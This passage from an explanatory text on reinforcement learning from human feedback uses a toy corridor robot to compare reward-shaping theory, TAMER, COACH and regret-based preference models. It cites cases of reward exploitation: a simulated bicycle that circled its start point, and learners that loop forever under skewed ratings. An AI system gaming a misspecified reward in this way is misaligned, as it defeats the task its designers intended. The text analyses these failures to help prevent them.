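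Halving the blame adds 2.5 to the loop between cells 2 and 3. Potential differences must cancel around a loop, so no potential could produce that extra. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change other than adding a potential difference or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Not every such change does. For example, cutting the blame by only a fifth would leave the loop's total at 3 − 4 = −1, and the robot would still go to the goal.

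The theorem also shows how to reward progress. If a trainer gives an extra 3 for each step right and ignores steps left, the loop yields a net reward of 3 − 2 = +1 after step penalties. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for each step left, the net reward returns to −2. This second scheme corresponds to a potential of −9, −6 and −3 in the three cells and 0 at the goal.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A trainer who praises progress but doesn't criticise setbacks gives the same kind of reward.

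In a task with more than one ending, the potential should be 0 at all of them. If a pit also ended the attempt and had a higher potential than the goal, the robot might go to the pit instead.

The potential can even change during learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2012 extension of the theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, in which each step adds the new state's potential on arrival and subtracts the old state's potential on departure, so the intermediate potentials still cancel. According to the survey, the guarantee can fail if a learner mixes old and new potentials in stored experience.

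A trainer whose reference point moves can cause that mixture. Suppose a designer collects ratings of correct moves while the robot is random and ratings of mistakes once it is nearly optimal. Moving right from cell 2 earns +3 and moving left from cell 3 earns −2, so going from cell 2 to cell 3 and back earns +1 in total. The trainer was fair both times, but the rating for reaching cell 3 was based on a value of −6 for that cell and the rating for leaving it on a value of −1, so the two values no longer cancel around the loop.

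### Shifted, missing and moving feedback

Suppose the trainer of the random robot adds 2 to every rating. Each loop now averages 1 per step, so a learner that adds up ratings loops forever, as expected in a task that ends at the goal. TAMER still moves right because the shift affects both moves equally. COACH also moves right on average, but its updates are noisier.

Under the label reading, the robot can't tell which move is better in cell 1, where moving right earns +3 and moving left earns +1, because both moves are now labelled correct. If it breaks the tie at random, it wastes a step or two before leaving the cell. If it always breaks ties in favour of left, it stays there. A shift of more than 5 would make every rating positive and the labels useless in all three cells. A learner that gives stronger praise more weight, like the intent-inferring dogs, would still prefer +3 to +1.

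Suppose the trainer praises accurately but withholds all blame. If an adding learner counts silence as 0, the loop between cells 2 and 3 earns +3. Moving right is still best under the other readings, because only that move ever earns praise. SABL could also learn from the silence if it had a model of the trainer's habits. But once the robot acts optimally, moving right earns 0 and moving left earns silence, so the trainer gives no useful feedback.

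A moving reference point produces a different pattern of failures. Suppose the robot learns from the original ratings and settles on moving right. The trainer then starts to demand more and subtracts 3 from every rating. The new ratings for moving right are −2 in cell 1, 0 in cell 2 and +2 in cell 3, while the robot's stored ratings for moving left are still −1, −3 and −5.

TAMER's prediction for moving right in cell 1 falls from +1 towards −2. Once it drops below −1, the robot turns left and bumps into the wall. The trainer rates that at −4, so TAMER soon goes back to moving right. If training stops before it does, the robot stays in cell 1. A label learner makes the same mistake later, once the new "wrong" labels for moving right outnumber the old "right" ones by enough. COACH doesn't store ratings, and the trainer applies the same standard to both moves at any one time, so the shift cancels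 out on average.

With this stricter trainer, the adding learner correctly learns to finish. Every loop has a negative total, while going straight from cell 1 to the goal earns −2 + 0 + 2 = 0.

| Trainer | Adds up feedback | TAMER | Right-or-wrong labels | COACH, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Halves blame | Loops | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
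| Adds 2 to everything | Loops | Reaches the goal | Undecided in cell 1 | Reaches the goal, with more noise |
| Withholds blame | Loops | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Later subtracts 3 | Reaches the goal | Turns left in cell 1 until new blame corrects it | Same mistake, but later | Reaches the goal on average |

COACH does best in the table, but the example suits it because the corridor has only two moves, the feedback is immediate, and the robot keeps trying both often enough to compare them. TAMER's only failure comes from mixing ratings that the trainer made by different standards.

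### Preferences that reflect regret

People who compare two clips also seem to judge them against a standard. In the usual model of such comparisons, the probability of choosing a clip depends on the total reward within it, or its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall *regret*. It is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

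regret = −Σ A\*(s,a)

A\* is the advantage over an optimal policy, as in the right-hand half of the corridor table.

Suppose one clip shows the robot walking from cell 1 to cell 3, and another shows it walking from cell 3 to cell 1. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 2 + 2 = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98 per cent.

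The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice, but the safe action would be better if the prize were 9. People who always chose the clip with the higher reward would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so a learner could never tell whether the gamble was worth taking. People who judged by regret would prefer the gamble to the safe action when the prize was 11, even in a clip where the agent lost, so their choices would identify the best policy.

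Knox and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited comparisons, preferences based on regret always determine the set of best policies, while preferences based on partial return sometimes don't.

The researchers then tested which model describes people better. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and ordinary steps cost a dollar or two. The workers compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

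The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. The improvement is small, and both models leave much of what people chose unexplained. More directly, when the difference in reward between two clips was the same, people still tended to prefer the one that improved the vehicle's position more.

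The regret model also led to better policies when there were few preferences to learn from. With more preferences, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better.

Regret is a form of reference dependence, but its reference point is the best policy, which doesn't change as the agent learns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people compared the vehicle with its usual behaviour. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best move, which they often can't do when the task is difficult.

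### Mistaking the optimal advantage for reward

Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper that if people judge clips by regret, a system that assumes they judge by reward will learn scores that approximate the optimal advantage rather than the reward. They then asked what happens if an agent adds those scores up.

Adding up the scores causes no problem when they are perfect. In the corridor, moving right scores 0 everywhere and moving left scores −1, −2 and −2. The best possible total from any cell is 0, and the robot gets it by never moving left. The discount factor makes no difference, because 0 stays 0 when discounted. In general, if the highest score in every state is 0, maximizing the total score leads to the same policy as taking the highest-scoring action in each state.

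Using the optimal advantage as the reward is also a case of potential-based shaping, with the optimal policy's value function as the potential. It may speed up learning, since the reward immediately shows whether a move was a mistake. In simulations with 100 grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from the optimal advantage, and from scores estimated from preferences, than from the true reward.

The mistake becomes harmful when estimation errors move the highest scores away from 0. A system that learns from comparisons alone could learn the corridor's scores with 1.5 added to each. The loop between cells 2 and 3 would then earn +1, and the robot would never finish.

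A designer could subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small grid worlds, adding up the scores worked exactly as well as taking the highest one. But they don't recommend it, because it could change the best policy if people had actually judged by reward. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for every move, so the subtraction would turn every reward into 0, leaving the robot no reason to go anywhere.

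Knox and colleagues also used the regret model to explain an odd feature of chatbot training. A system learns to score replies from people's comparisons, then trains the chatbot to maximise each reply's score separately, as if nothing later in the conversation mattered. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, because the score already accounts for the rest of the conversation. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), later work derived the main method for fine-tuning language models from either assumption, so the method's success is little evidence for one model of human preferences over the other.

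### A better action or a lower standard?

Some questions about a trainer's feedback would remain open even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions fit the same data equally well. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in practice.

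In the corridor, the fair trainer's ratings fit both a penalty of 1 per step and a reward equal to the ratings themselves. Both send the robot to the goal. But suppose someone builds a door so that moving left from cell 1 leads straight to the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, the robot should use the door, because it then reaches the goal in one step instead of three. A robot that treats the old ratings as rewards expects −1 for using the door and +9 for walking the length of the corridor, so it ignores the door.

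The learner also doesn't know the trainer's standard. A rating of +3 for moving right from cell 2 could come from a trainer who had expected −10 and thinks the move is worth −7. It could also come from one who had expected −5 and thinks the move is worth −2 because the robot will do everything right afterwards. If the rating later rises to +5, the learner can't tell from feedback alone whether the trainer now thinks more of the move or expects less of the robot.

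A designer can detect generosity by averaging the ratings only by assuming that the trainer compares the robot with its actual average. Advantages average zero over the actions an agent takes, so under that assumption a fair trainer's ratings would also average zero. For the random robot, a trainer who halves blame gives averages of +0.25, +0.75 and +1.25 in the three cells, while a trainer who adds 2 to everything gives an average of +2 in each. The designer needs the same assumption to distinguish these two trainers, because a fair trainer who underestimated the robot by 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 would give the same averages as the one who halves blame.

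In the earlier example, the trainer's standard rose by 3 in every cell, so the designer could detect the shift by having the trainer rate the same clip again, and then correct for it. When the trainer instead follows the robot from random to optimal behaviour, the ratings for moving right fall by 1, 3 and 5 in the three cells. A correction based on a repeated clip from cell 3 would then be wrong for cell 1, so the designer would need repeated clips from each part of the task.

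A designer can also ask what the trainer expects. If the trainer says the robot will probably need 10 more steps from cell 2 and then gives +3 for moving right, the move is worth about −7 to them. This assumes the trainer's ratings and predictions use the same scale, which the designer could check on a few moves with known results.

Comparing feedback given close together in time, as in Pref-GUIDE, cancels out the trainer's standard only if that standard is the same for both moves. It may differ if the moves start from different cells. For the random robot's trainer, moving right from cell 3 beats moving right from cell 1 by 5 to 1, although each is the best move available in its cell. The comparison reflects how much the trainer expected in each cell as well as how good each move was.
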